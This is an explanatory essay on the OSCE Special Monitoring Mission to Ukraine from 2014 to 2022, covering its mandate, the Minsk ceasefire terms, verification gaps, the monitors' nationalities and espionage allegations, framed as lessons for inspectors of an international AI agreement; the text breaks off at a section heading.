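# The OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine and the limits of multinational monitors

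## The conflict in eastern Ukraine and the mission sent to watch it

The OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine was an unarmed civilian mission that observed and reported on security in Ukraine from March 2014 to March 2022. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states, sent it at Ukraine's request a few weeks before fighting broke out in the east. For most of that time, the mission monitored a ceasefire that never held for long. Its monitors came from more than 40 states, including Russia, which armed one side and denied taking part in the fighting. Inspectors checking an international agreement on AI could be in much the same position, with colleagues from rival states and a host government that would rather they saw little.

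### The OSCE and its rule of consensus

The OSCE grew out of the Cold War talks that produced the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Its members, called participating States, include the United States, Canada, Russia, Ukraine and every country of the European Union. It has no troops. It also lacks a universally accepted legal status, so it has to negotiate the protection of its staff separately with each host country. In Ukraine that took twelve weeks from the day the mission deployed.

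The Permanent Council in Vienna, the OSCE's regular decision-making body, works by consensus, so a single objection stops a proposal. The rule applies to creating a mission, setting its terms and renewing it. The Ukraine mission's first mandate ran for six months, and from 2015 the Council extended it a year at a time. Any of the 57 states could therefore end the mission when it came up for renewal, as Russia did in March 2022. *Achievements and Limitations of the OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (2021), a report from SCEEUS, a Stockholm research centre on eastern Europe, describes the standing threat of a Russian veto as a constraint on the OSCE's daily conduct as well as its formal decisions. But consensus also made the mission hard to dismiss as the tool of one bloc, because all 57 states had approved it. Ertuğrul Apakan, the Turkish diplomat who led the mission until 2019,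 wrote in *A Peaceful Presence*, the OSCE's study of the first five years, that the unanimous backing showed a widely shared sense of responsibility.

Ukraine held the OSCE's rotating chairmanship in 2013, but as protests against President Viktor Yanukovych spread that winter, his government was at first reluctant to involve the organisation and insisted that it had matters under control. Yanukovych fell in late February 2014. On 3 March the interim government asked for a mission, which Switzerland, the new chair, had already proposed to the UN Security Council.

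The European Union was a possible alternative. Lamberto Zannier, then the OSCE's Secretary General, recalls in the OSCE study that the EU seemed to be considering its own mission, in close contact with the new leadership in Kyiv, and that it opposed an OSCE presence. He says the idea lost ground because an EU deployment would have come too late and people in eastern Ukraine might not have welcomed a Western-led operation. Russia belonged to the OSCE and softened its opposition once it had assurances that Russians could serve in the mission. Zannier had his own institution to defend, but the OSCE did deploy quickly. Its first staff reached Kyiv within 24 hours of the Council's decision on 21 March, 22 days after negotiations on the mandate began.

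Russia's Security Council veto over any UN force only partly explains why the OSCE sent the monitors, since Russia could have blocked the OSCE as well. The OSCE offered a more modest mission of a hundred unarmed civilians, which Moscow and Kyiv could both accept as long as the text stayed ambiguous about Crimea. Later attempts at something stronger failed. SCEEUS reports that Western governments were not ready to send troops, that Russia opposed such a force in the Security Council, and that Ukraine and the West turned down a very small UN operation that Russia had proposed. When President Petro Poroshenko suggested in 2016 that the OSCE monitors carry arms, every other party refused, partly because weapons would have exposed the monitors to new threats.

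### The war and the two Minsk agreements

In early 2014, Russia occupied and annexed Ukraine's Crimean peninsula. Pro-Russian protests were also growing in the eastern regions, and on 6 April crowds broke into government buildings in Donetsk, Luhansk and Kharkiv. The police retook the building in Kharkiv, but the occupiers kept the regional administration in Donetsk and the security service building in Luhansk. Monitors outside described the events to Kyiv by telephone, often as they happened.

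In mid-April the government launched what it called an Anti-Terrorist Operation to regain the territory it had lost. On 11 May the separatists held "referendums" and then declared the independence of the Donetsk and Luhansk "people's republics". In its reports, the mission calls the forces of these entities "armed formations", a phrase that leaves open whose forces they were. Within months the monitors were reporting tanks, heavy artillery and rocket launchers in the two regions, which are together known as the Donbas. On 17 July a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over the Donetsk region, killing all 298 people on board.

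Talks in Minsk, Belarus, produced a first ceasefire agreement in September 2014. It consisted of a Protocol and a Memorandum, and the Memorandum required both sides to pull guns of more than 100 mm calibre at least 15 km back from a new contact line. The ceasefire collapsed in January 2015, when the armed formations captured what remained of Donetsk airport and pushed towards the railway junction of Debaltseve. The second agreement, the Package of Measures of 12 February 2015, was meant to implement the first, and the UN Security Council endorsed it five days later.

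No offensive on that scale followed for seven years. The two armies dug in along a contact line of about 480 km and shelled each other at well-known hotspots. From 2016 to 2019 the mission recorded about 300,000 to 400,000 ceasefire violations a year. New truces at Easter or the start of the school year brought short lulls. On 24 February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the OSCE evacuated its staff.

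Negotiations took place at two levels. The leaders of France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine met in the Normandy format. Below them, the Trilateral Contact Group, founded in June 2014, brought together representatives of Ukraine, Russia and the OSCE, with an OSCE envoy guiding the talks. Its members signed the Minsk documents, and two senior figures from the armed formations initialled them in a personal capacity. From May 2015 the group had a working party on security, run by the head of the mission, the Chief Monitor, who therefore both directed the patrols and led the discussion of their findings.

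In September 2014, the presidents of Ukraine and Russia agreed to create a separate military body, the Joint Centre for Control and Co-ordination (JCCC), to which each country sent about 75 officers. Later agreements gave it the tasks of supporting the ceasefire, protecting the monitors and responding quickly to any obstruction of their work, but nobody ever settled its terms of reference. Marcel Peško, who directed the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, wrote in *The OSCE's Engagement in Response to the Crisis in Ukraine* that the JCCC was essential to the monitors' security and access but could not bring about full respect for the ceasefire. The two contingents gradually separated until each worked on its own side of the contact line. The Russian officers left Ukraine on 19 December 2017.

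### Russia's denial and the findings on control

Russia had staff officers in the JCCC and had signed the Minsk documents, but it maintained that it was not a party to the conflict, which it described as a civil war among Ukrainians. The Trilateral Contact Group argued for years over who the parties were. The OSCE, which needed Russia's consent for everything it did, never formally called the conflict a war between two of its members.

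The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights, but must first decide whether the events fell within the accused state's jurisdiction. The court's *Eastern Ukraine and flight MH17 case declared partly admissible* (2023) reports that in January 2023, 17 judges held that Russia had had effective control over all the separatist-held areas from 11 May 2014, because of its military presence and the decisive influence it had gained through military, political and economic support. The judges found it proven beyond reasonable doubt that Russian military personnel were active in the Donbas from April 2014 and that Russian troops were there on a large scale by August of that year at the latest. Russia had also supplied weapons from the earliest days of the two "republics" and had fired artillery when the separatists asked for it.

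The European Court of Human Rights delivered its final judgment on 9 July 2025. According to the court's *The Court holds Russia accountable for widespread and flagrant abuses* (2025), the judges saw no sign that Russian control had weakened since the first hearing, and they held Russia responsible for the acts of the separatist armed groups as well as its own army. Russia did not take part in this second stage, but it had filed written arguments and appeared at the January 2022 hearing that led to the 2023 decision, so the court made its central finding on control in a case that Russia contested.

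OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre, regards the 2025 judgment as a landmark because the same court had ruled in 2021, in a case about Russia's war with Georgia, that the chaos of active fighting made it impossible to tell who controlled what. OSW expects enforcement to achieve little.

Both rulings came after the mission had closed. While it operated, its monitors answered to 57 governments that disagreed about who was fighting whom.

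### The mission's size, budget and working day

The mission began with 100 monitors and had 358 in the field by the end of 2014. In March 2015 the Permanent Council raised the ceiling to 1,000, though the number levelled off at around 800. Including other staff, the mission had roughly 1,400 members by 2019. Participating States lent it most of its monitors. The first monitors tended to have worked in human rights or diplomacy, and later arrivals more often came from armies and police forces.

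The mission was very large for the OSCE. According to Peško, in 2016 it had some 1,300 people and cost almost 99 million euros a year, while the rest of the organisation had about 2,300 staff and 141 million euros. The mission's annual budget later passed 100 million euros. The money came from outside the OSCE's regular budget.

A head office in Kyiv directed monitoring teams in ten cities, from Lviv and Chernivtsi in the west to Donetsk and Luhansk in the east. The two eastern teams soon grew much larger than the others and opened patrol hubs and smaller forward bases near the contact line. By the spring of 2021, according to SCEEUS, 578 monitors worked in the Donbas and 187 in the rest of the country. SCEEUS still judged the mission too small for a conflict zone of more than 17,000 square kilometres. There was only one monitor for about every 29 square kilometres, and leave, illness and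 office work reduced the number available to patrol.

A patrol day started at one of the hubs. The OSCE's *Delta 9 Patrol* describes a patrol leader in Donetsk attending a 7:30 briefing for instructions and a security update. At the Kramatorsk hub, on the government side, the briefing could include what colleagues in Kyiv had seen overnight through a fixed camera at the Maiorsk crossing point, according to another OSCE account, in which a single vehicle might carry a Ukrainian and an Italian. The team put on flak jackets and helmets, took a paramedic along and drove towards the contact line in five-ton armoured vehicles. There the monitors noted the time, direction and estimated distance of each explosion or burst of fire they saw or heard, and the type of weapon if they could tell. They generally kept to paved roads because of mines and did not patrol after dark, deputy chief monitor Mark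 Etherington told the Kyiv Post. Monitors staying near the line could still listen at night. On 16 October 2016, over more than six hours in the town of Svitlodarsk, they heard 54 explosions that they took for recoilless-gun rounds and some 300 bursts of heavier automatic fire three to four kilometres away, according to the OSCE daily report. Staff in Kyiv combined the notes from all the teams and published them once Vienna had cleared the text.

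### Monitoring, verification and attribution

Monitoring means observing and reporting, so a patrol that sees four howitzers in a depot and writes this down has monitored them. Verification means checking the facts against a commitment. If one side has promised to withdraw its howitzers, finding four in a depot proves little unless that side has also declared how many it owns and where it keeps them. Arms-control specialists call such a declaration baseline information. Under the Package of Measures, the OSCE was to verify the withdrawal of heavy weapons as well as monitor it, but four years later the mission was still requesting the baseline information. Without it, the OSCE study concedes, the mission "could monitor but not verify" the weapons that the sides had declared withdrawn.

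The mission would report that a shell had come from the south-east and what sort of gun had probably fired it, but it avoided attribution, which means stating which side was responsible. According to the OSCE study, this restraint is a duty of impartiality, because a mission that assigns blame becomes an arbiter. Some participating States found the reports too vague and called on the mission to say who was responsible. Despite the mission's restraint, governments quoted its reports against one another in the Permanent Council.

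## What the mandate and the ceasefire agreements required, and what they left undefined

The Permanent Council wrote the mission's mandate in March 2014, before the war began. Over the next two and a half years, the negotiators in Minsk gave the mission a ceasefire, a weapons withdrawal and three disengagement areas to monitor, but the Council never changed the mandate.

### Decision 1117

The 57 participating States adopted *Permanent Council Decision No. 1117*, also published in Russian as *Решение № 1117* (2014), on 21 March 2014. The mission was to help reduce tensions and foster peace, stability and security throughout Ukraine, and to monitor and support the implementation of all OSCE commitments. The Council told the monitors to report on the security situation, establish the facts of specific incidents, monitor respect for human rights (including those of national minorities), stay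 in contact with authorities and residents, and facilitate dialogue on the ground. The decision's ten points fill less than three pages and do not mention ceasefires or weapons.

Under the decision, mission members were also to have safe and secure access throughout Ukraine. It did not specify who had to provide that access, or any remedy if someone refused. The monitors' only recourse was to report restrictions on their freedom of movement and other impediments to their work, which was another task the Council had given them.

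The Council could extend the six-month mandate only if Ukraine asked, so Ukraine could end the mission by not requesting an extension. According to Neukirch's *The Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (2015), the Chief Monitor could increase the number of monitors from the initial 100 to as many as 500 on his own. The Council also listed nine cities besides the head office in Kyiv, none of them in Crimea, but any change to that list required a new decision by consensus.

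### A text that two sides could read in opposite ways

The negotiations took almost three weeks. According to the analyst Stephanie Liechtenstein's *OSCE to send Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (2014), the main obstacle was where the mission would deploy, ahead of who would serve on it. Russia at first refused to take part in the talks. Thomas Greminger, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the Council, recalls in the OSCE study that Switzerland's president, Didier Burkhalter, won over Vladimir Putin by arguing that monitors could help protect Ukraine's Russian-speaking minority. The interim government in Kyiv was persuaded, with Berlin's backing, to accept a vague definition of where the mission would work.

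The diplomats did not mention Crimea in the text. They wrote "throughout Ukraine" and left each government to interpret where Ukraine's borders lay. OSCE rules allow a state that has joined a consensus to attach an interpretative statement, a formal note of how it understands the decision, and four states did so that night. Ukraine said the mandate covered its internationally recognised territory, including Crimea. The United States agreed and added that every participating State had to let the monitors in. Canada expected access to all of Ukraine as defined in the Ukrainian constitution. Russia said the mandate reflected the "political and legal realities" that followed from Crimea and Sevastopol having become part of the Russian Federation.

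The envoys then repeated these positions to the press. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, quoted Russia's Andrei Kelin as saying the mandate excluded Crimea because it was Russian, and Daniel Baer of the United States as saying the mandate covered Crimea because it was Ukrainian. RFE/RL itself stated as fact that the mandate did not permit deployment to Crimea. Greminger told Swiss television the next day that the mandate did not exclude deployment there at a later stage.

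In practice the list of cities settled the matter in Russia's favour, because opening an office in Simferopol or Sevastopol would have required a Council decision, which Russia could block. Armed men had already turned back OSCE personnel who tried several times that March to enter Crimea on a separate military inspection, and the monitors never got in either.

The governments restated their positions when the mandate came up for renewal. The same four attached statements to the first extension, *Permanent Council Decision No. 1129*. In 2018, Ukraine again asserted the mission's right to full access to Crimea and Sevastopol, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM's mandate in Ukraine extended until March 31, 2019*. The number of statements had grown to six by the OSCE's *1263rd Special Plenary Meeting of the Permanent Council*, which extended the mandate again.

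### Why nobody reopened the mandate

By the summer of 2014 the monitors were working in an armed conflict under a mandate written to prevent one. The obvious remedy was a new mandate with a section on the ceasefire. *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz 2025), a policy brief for the Berlin think tank GPPi, draws on nine interviews with former mission staff and officials who helped set up or manage the mission. It attributes the failure to update the mandate largely to fear that the 57 OSCE states would not agree a second time. The fear was reasonable, because a government that requested a ceasefire clause would have invited others to raise Crimea.

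The original wording was also broad enough to cover ceasefire monitoring, since counting explosions and looking for howitzers are both ways of reporting on the security situation. When the foreign ministers of France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine called on 2 July 2014 for the mission to monitor a ceasefire, they added "in line with its mandate", which became the standard formula. Apakan, the Chief Monitor, kept to it even after he began chairing the security talks in Minsk. According to Martin Sajdik, who led those negotiations for the OSCE, Apakan always insisted that the mission acted on the Council's mandate alone.

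The mandate's loose wording caused trouble inside the mission. Friedrich and Mackiewicz report that its leaders never drafted a Mission Implementation Plan, the standard document that turns a mandate into concrete tasks. This gave staff considerable freedom, but some did not know exactly what their job was, and at times they could not explain to people living near the contact line why they were there. Verjee (2022), in *Ceasefire monitoring under fire*, also lists differing interpretations of the mandate as a factor that weakened the monitoring. According to the OSCE study, the mission could take on the Minsk tasks only because the wording was flexible, though other crises might need more prescriptive language.

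### Twelve weeks without immunity

The promise of safe access also needed a basis in Ukrainian law. The OSCE has no universally accepted legal personality (the capacity to sign contracts and treaties in its own name), so it could not sign the usual status-of-mission agreement with Ukraine and relied on a memorandum of understanding instead.

Lisa Tabassi, who headed the OSCE's legal office, writes in the OSCE study that the mission had no legal status in Ukraine for its first three weeks, from 22 March to 14 April 2014. It could not open a bank account, sign a contract, issue number plates or import armoured vehicles. Ukraine signed the memorandum on 14 April and began to apply most of it at once, but the articles on privileges and immunities needed parliament's approval and did not take effect until 13 June, twelve weeks after the first monitors arrived.

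During those twelve weeks the monitors had no formal immunity for their official acts, and the OSCE did not know who would be liable if one of them caused damage or came to harm. Armed groups abducted eight monitors in that period. Ukraine had duties under a 1973 convention on crimes against diplomats and other protected persons, but as Tabassi points out, that protection applies only after a crime has been committed. The monitors' letters of appointment also gave them protected status in Austria, but this did little to protect them in Donetsk.

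Tabassi calls twelve weeks remarkably swift for an agreement of this kind. Zannier, the Secretary General, recalls that his staff had negotiated the terms with Ukraine before the Council voted. The delay came from ratification by Ukraine, which had just lost its government and was about to elect a president.

The memorandum also had gaps. It covered the mission but not other OSCE officials, so the Secretary General travelled to Ukraine with roughly the legal standing of a tourist, or at best an official guest. It did not make clear whether Ukrainian staff owed income tax. Four countries offered to lend the mission military drones, but their defence ministries could not reach an agreement with a body whose legal status was so uncertain, and the OSCE had to use commercial suppliers. The memorandum bound only Ukraine. On the other side of the contact line, the monitors depended on armed formations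 that had signed no such agreement, and the OSCE's lawyers had to work out how to pay for lodgings there without breaking the organisation's own financial rules.

### The security terms of Minsk

The Memorandum of September 2014 required each side to pull guns above 100 mm back 15 km, which would have left a zone at least 30 km wide without heavy artillery. The mission was to deploy into this zone within 24 hours.

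The Package of Measures of February 2015 widened the zone according to the range of the weapons. It called for at least 50 km between the two sides' artillery of 100 mm and above, 70 km between most multiple rocket launchers, and 140 km between the heaviest rocket launchers and tactical missiles. Each side was to pull back half the distance. The OSCE was to check the withdrawal from its first day, using satellites, drones and any other equipment it needed. The new text omitted an earlier provision for monitoring the Russian border.

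The negotiators later added some detail. An Addendum of 29 September 2015 extended the withdrawal to tanks, artillery up to 100 mm, and mortars up to 120 mm. On 3 March 2016, the Trilateral Contact Group agreed to clear mines and end live-fire exercises near the contact line. None of these texts was public, so people living along the line could not read the rules meant to protect them.

The last addition was the framework decision of 21 September 2016 on disengagement, which meant pulling back soldiers and equipment from positions where they faced each other at close range. A proposal to disengage along the whole line failed, and the sides settled for three pilot areas at Stanytsia Luhanska, Zolote and Petrivske. They soon declared disengagement complete at Zolote and Petrivske, then gradually moved back in. At Stanytsia Luhanska, where a broken footbridge was the only civilian crossing in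 the Luhansk region, little happened until the summer of 2019, when the two sides pulled back. Workers rebuilt the bridge that November.

### No definition of a violation and no agreed line

None of these documents defined a ceasefire violation. According to Friedrich and Mackiewicz, who draw on an account by the former deputy chief monitor Alexander Hug, the texts used the terms "ban on firing", "cessation of the use of weapons" or "comprehensive ceasefire", mostly without further detail. A ban on firing might or might not cover a tank crew practising on a range a few kilometres behind the front. The parties dealt with that case only in the exercise ban of March 2016. The mission had to decide what to count as a violation, and either side could dispute its choice.

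The signatories did not agree on the line of contact either. After the armed formations' advance around Debaltseve, the Package of Measures required Ukrainian forces to measure their withdrawal from the actual front, and the armed formations to measure theirs from the line of September 2014. Whether a howitzer was legally placed could therefore depend on which line was used. Both sides later edged forward into ground that neither had controlled, and the signatories continued to disagree about where the line ran. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, lists the coordinates of the security zone among the basic parameters missing from the Minsk agreements.

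### Counting guns without a baseline

Even with an agreed line, the monitors could not have verified the withdrawal, because neither side would declare what weapons it had. Suppose one side has 60 undeclared howitzers. The monitors visit a storage site well behind the withdrawal line, count 24 howitzers and note the serial numbers. They now know that 24 howitzers were in the right place that morning. The other 36 could be in a repair plant, at another depot or in a barn five kilometres from the front, and the monitors have no inventory showing that these guns exist.

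A month later the monitors return and find 20 of the 24 howitzers. No document specifies where the other four ought to be, so the monitors cannot tell whether they were moved to another depot or returned to the front. Finding all 24 would also have proved little, since a side can leave its worn-out guns in storage and keep firing the good ones.

Suppose the same side has declared 60 howitzers, by serial number, at three named sites. The monitors can visit all three sites on one day and look for those numbers. If they find 57, they can ask about the three missing guns by serial number. The side could falsely declare only 50, but then any howitzer found with an unlisted number would expose the lie.

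Without a baseline count of each side's weapons, the mission could still show that a side had failed to withdraw, because a single gun in the wrong place was a breach. But it could not confirm that a side had withdrawn everything, so a commander who pulled back all his guns got no more credit than one who hid half of them.

The Package of Measures required verification but not a declaration of weapons and their locations. Only the Addendum of September 2015, which covered the lighter weapons, specifically required baseline information and the locations of permanent storage sites. The mission maintained running inventories of the weapons the sides had declared withdrawn and of those its patrols found in or near areas where they were not allowed. Apakan wrote to the signatories many times but did not obtain the missing declarations. The sides probably withheld them because a list of guns and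 their locations would have been very useful to the enemy's artillery.

### Breaches without consequences

The Minsk agreements had no mechanism for adjudicating incidents and no penalty for non-compliance, as Charap and colleagues note. If a patrol found a rocket launcher inside the zone, the mission could publish the fact the next day and the working group in Minsk could discuss it, but the agreements provided for no further step. The mission did not state which side was responsible.

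Friedrich and Mackiewicz call this the most dramatic design flaw in the ceasefire. Their interviewees describe talks without fixed rules on who set the agenda or how to record a decision, so the parties kept arguing the same points. Russia would raise individual Ukrainian violations at every level, up to calls between heads of state. The participating States kept returning to the mission's size and equipment. According to the brief, adding monitors let governments feel that they were acting, although everyone involved knew that more observers could not make up for the missing mechanism.

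The brief concludes that a new mission is worth sending only if the means of punishing a breach are already in place. It suggests either a strong military force behind the monitors or economic sanctions that take effect automatically once violations pass an agreed threshold. It says these measures should fall on Russia alone, as the aggressor. It also says Ukraine and its partners should decide beforehand how weak an agreement they would accept, and be ready to leave the negotiations if the offer is worse. The brief applies this test to deals with no sanctions mechanism and to provisions too vague for anyone to observe. Verjee, writing three years earlier, also wanted the parties to agree on consequences in advance.

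The usual reply is that a stricter text would have produced no mission at all. Greminger attributes the success of the 2014 talks to wording on geography that everyone could accept. An automatic penalty against Russia would have needed Russia's consent in the Permanent Council and its signature in Minsk. Friedrich and Mackiewicz themselves accept that an agreement may have been impossible without vague language, and that Ukraine, under heavy military pressure, probably could not have obtained better terms.

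The reply convincingly explains why the texts came out as they did. It is less convincing as evidence that penalties were impossible, because outside powers can commit themselves to penalties without the offender's signature. European Union leaders did something similar in March 2015, when they tied the duration of their economic sanctions on Russia to the full implementation of Minsk. But that was a single condition covering the whole agreement, including its political clauses, so an extra thousand explosions in a week or a hundred missing howitzers did not change the sanctions. Friedrich and Mackiewicz want a graduated response linked to what monitors record, and governments could draw one up among themselves. They might not carry it out, however, and the brief leaves open whether it would deter Russia even if they did.

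Precise wording may not by itself make a ceasefire more likely to hold. Charap and colleagues reviewed the research on ceasefires after wars between states and found that specific agreements "may be" more successfully implemented than vague ones. They are right to be cautious, because governments that mean to keep a ceasefire have less reason to resist exact terms, so a precise text may partly reflect good intentions. In September 2015, the parties to Minsk accepted a precise duty to declare their lighter weapons and then ignored it.

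The RAND study also proposes regular reviews of a ceasefire and conditions, such as repeated non-compliance, that would automatically reopen the agreement for negotiation. Such a provision may be easier to negotiate because the parties would not have to agree on punishments in advance. The Minsk agreements had no such provision, and when the parties missed deadlines, they carried on as before. The mission's mandate did come up for renewal, but because every participating State had a veto, they could in practice only keep the March 2014 text or end the mission.

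## Nationality of the monitors and the dispute over Russian staff

Russia accepted the March 2014 mandate on the understanding that Russians would help carry it out. In the OSCE study, Zannier recalls that the Russian ambassador asked him how many Russian observers could take part. Zannier replied that it would depend on how much Russia contributed to the OSCE budget. His answer "seemed enough to finally lift Russia's objection", he writes, and the Swiss chairmanship could then request formal planning for a mission that the secretariat had already been planning discreetly.

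Zannier was recalling, several years later, a conversation in which he had the leading part, while Greminger credits Burkhalter's appeal to Putin. Both accounts could be right, since Putin may have accepted the idea of a mission while his ambassador was still settling its terms. Russia did not need a special privilege to offer monitors, because participating States could generally do so. Ukraine, the host, supplied no monitors, and its citizens could join the mission only as national staff, working as interpreters, assistants, advisers and administrators.

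### Who the monitors were

The mission regularly published its monitors' nationalities. The OSCE's *Status Report* (2015) lists 489 monitors on 1 July 2015, with Americans, Poles and Russians as the three largest groups. The *Status Report* (2018) lists 721 on 17 September 2018, by which time British monitors outnumbered Americans by one. The *Status Report* (2021) lists 699 on 23 August 2021, when Bosnia and Herzegovina supplied almost as many monitors as the United States.

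| Monitors from | July 2015 | September 2018 | August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49 | 59 | 59 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 12 | 43 | 54 |
| Bulgaria | 10 | 36 | 44 |
| United Kingdom | 17 | 60 | 42 |
| Moldova | 14 | 35 | 39 |
| Russia | 26 | 39 | 33 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 9 | 23 | 31 |
| Poland | 27 | 36 | 27 |
| Finland | 25 | 21 | 17 |
| All countries | 489 | 721 | 699 |

Russians made up about one in twenty monitors on all three dates. Their number varied slightly, and the OSCE's *Status Report* for 8 March 2021 still lists 39, but they never came close to a majority. Deputy chief monitor Alexander Hug told a US congressional commission in November 2017 that between 50% and 60% of the monitors came from the European Union, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

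The Russians tended to work where the fighting was. In November 2014 the mission had 19 Russian members, 11 of whom were monitors in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE mission in Ukraine includes 301 observers*. It also had 30 Americans, 11 of whom worked in the two regions. A year later the OSCE's offices in Austria and Kyiv told Ukrainian television that the monitoring groups in the Donbas included 32 Russians, Interfax-Ukraine reported. That month the mission's spokesman said there were about 35 Russians in the whole country. If both figures are right, nearly every Russian monitor was in the conflict zone by then, but the television report may have applied a national total to the Donbas.

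Hug told the commission that patrols along the contact line were "never uniform", meaning that the monitors in each patrol came from different countries. A Russian monitor who wanted to keep an observation out of a report would have had to leave it out in front of colleagues who had seen the same thing. But mixed patrols could not prevent a monitor from later telling someone else what he had seen.

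### How secondment worked

Most monitors were on loan from their governments. When the OSCE announced a vacancy, interested governments recruited candidates at home and nominated them, and the mission chose from among the nominees. The home government usually paid the monitor and could recall them.

While governments found people, the OSCE filled in with its own staff. Within four days of the Council's decision it had sent 41 of them to Ukraine, 32 from the secretariat and nine from other field operations. By the end of April, secondees and other new arrivals had replaced most of them. Recruitment slowed as the mission grew. Drawing on the experience of German secondees, Wittkowsky (2022) reports in *Preparing for Future OSCE Missions* that hiring took far too long, which left the mission with a serious backlog of vacancies at almost all times.

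Staff were often poorly suited to the work. Wittkowsky blames overly academic job descriptions, which brought in monitors with university degrees who were then given tasks well below their qualifications. According to Friedrich and Mackiewicz, some overqualified staff ended up driving armoured vehicles in the early years. Analysts who could read drone imagery were hard to recruit because governments did not have them in their candidate pools or the pay was too low. Several interviewees thought there were too many former soldiers, yet serving soldiers, who would have known more about the weapons in use, could not join.

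Two monitors doing the same job could also earn different amounts because some governments added their own financial incentives. Friedrich and Mackiewicz report that this caused tension within the mission.

The mission also could not correct its shortage of women by itself. Governments nominated very few women in 2014, and Apakan appealed to them several times to nominate more. Women made up only about a fifth of the monitors in August 2021, roughly the same share as in July 2015.

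Home governments' power to recall monitors mattered most when the work became dangerous. Governments differed in how much risk they would accept, and they generally accepted less after a member of the mission died in April 2017. Some barred their secondees from high-risk areas. Friedrich and Mackiewicz, citing a former leader of the mission, write that governments recalled some monitors while they were on patrol. In early 2022, shortly before the invasion, several states told their secondees to leave Ukraine within days. The mission could only explain, in a statement carried by Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM makes statement due to decision of some countries*, that the secondment system allowed this.

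A government could withdraw its secondees much more easily than the mission could dismiss them. The mission had no clear procedure for holding secondees to account, and each dismissal was politically sensitive. Managers commonly moved poor performers to another team or region instead. SCEEUS recommended in 2021 that the mission replace inept staff swiftly and without "politicization by the sending participating state". This would have been difficult because the offended government could veto the next extension of the mandate. Wittkowsky notes that the mission's leaders owed their posts to political bargaining among the participating governments.

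Every government that seconded monitors had people inside the mission who depended on it for their careers and usually their salaries. Most governments had no reason to misuse that dependence, but Russia was fighting in the country its secondees were observing.

### The monitor in Sievierodonetsk

The best-documented case concerns a monitor named Maksim Udovichenko. In October 2015 Ukrainian television broadcast footage of him in Sievierodonetsk, a government-held city in the east. According to RFE/RL's *That Time A Russian OSCE Monitor In Ukraine Got Drunk*, he told an elderly woman that her Ukraine was rubbish and that great Russia stood nearby. In a second video, secretly recorded in a hotel room, he held a beer and appeared drunk. He said he was a retired lieutenant colonel of Spetsnaz, Russia's special forces, who had commanded a unit in Chechnya in 1994 and left the army in 2010.

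The mission dismissed him. Its spokesman, Michael Bociurkiw, said he had broken the code of conduct by abusing alcohol, and that the code also required monitors to be professional and impartial. The mission removed him quickly for a secondee, probably because no government could easily defend him after the video aired.

The reports differ on what Udovichenko admitted about his past. The television report called him an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Kyiv Post's *OSCE's impartiality questioned as monitor turns out to be ex-Russian intelligence officer* reported that he said on camera he had recently served in it. Russia's army Spetsnaz units come under the GRU, so the Kyiv Post and RFE/RL may be describing the same career. Three years later, the businessman Paul Niland wrote in the Atlantic Council's *Russia has no place in the OSCE special monitoring mission in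 Ukraine* that Udovichenko had admitted to being a Russian spy.

The footage shows that Russia had sent a monitor who despised Ukraine and claimed to have been a special forces officer, but it does not show that he was collecting intelligence in 2015. Bociurkiw pointed out that more than half of all the monitors had served in armies or law enforcement agencies, so a military past is weak evidence of spying.

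### The leaked files

On 17 July 2018 the German broadcaster ARD reported that Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, had obtained internal documents of the mission, including dossiers on hundreds of staff members. According to RFE/RL's *OSCE's Ukraine Observer Mission 'Concerned' About Reported Russian Spy Leak*, the dossiers recorded monitors' telephone numbers, finances, weakness for alcohol and the types of women they liked. Such details are useful mainly for blackmail or recruitment. ARD traced the documents to a spy who was likely a member of the mission's staff.

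The mission neither confirmed nor denied that the documents were real, telling RFE/RL that it could not comment on documents of unknown origin without proper verification. In its OSCE statement, it promised to examine the allegations "thoroughly in accordance with established procedures". Its media officer, Iryna Korobko, called the affair "a big blow" in AFP's *OSCE Ukraine mission says claim of Russian spying 'big blow'* (2018) and said the mission would look into what had happened and how. Two days after the broadcast, the Ukrainian foreign ministry asked what the mission would do to prevent a repetition, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine wants to know what OSCE is doing to prevent Russian espionage*.

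If the documents were genuine, someone had badly compromised the mission, but RFE/RL's and AFP's accounts of the ARD broadcast do not give the source's nationality. According to Niland's article, the broadcast showed that some Russian monitors were spies linked to military intelligence and had gathered the personal details themselves. That may be so, but a monitor from another country or a member of the office staff could also have copied the files.

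Niland also reports an allegation from an unnamed former monitor, who said that a Russian diplomat serving in the mission had tried to recruit him in 2016 and seemed to know a great deal about his background. Niland repeats claims that Russian monitors had altered field reports, but acknowledges that the claims needed more reporting to verify.

Later studies repeat the suspicion without adding much evidence. Friedrich and Mackiewicz write that many of the Russian monitors, "if not all", were suspected of spying, and cite *The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* by Härtel, Pisarenko and Umland (2021). SCEEUS says that some Russians were under suspicion and cites a newspaper article about Udovichenko. Andreas Umland wrote the SCEEUS report and co-wrote the 2021 study, so these publications are not fully independent of one another. They do establish that the suspicion was widespread,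 which was damaging whether or not it was justified, because a monitor who thinks a colleague reports to Moscow will be careful about what he says in front of him.

Some of Friedrich and Mackiewicz's interviewees suggested that monitors of other nationalities also passed information to the Kremlin or to the armed formations. The brief gives no names, countries or incidents. The suggestion is plausible, because the kind of dossier ARD described would be most useful against people who did not already work for Russia, but on this evidence it remains hearsay.

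Information could also reach the other side without a spy. In January 2017 Hug said publicly in occupied Donetsk that he had seen Ukrainian forces setting up new positions near a water filter station. Russian media quoted him, and fighting followed. Härtel and colleagues recount that the news site *Ukrainska Pravda* argued his remarks had revealed the positions and might have provoked the attack, but they do not judge whether the accusation was fair. Because the mission published its observations every day, each army was bound to learn something about the other, and removing the Russian monitors would not have changed that.

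### Russia's accusations against Ukrainian staff

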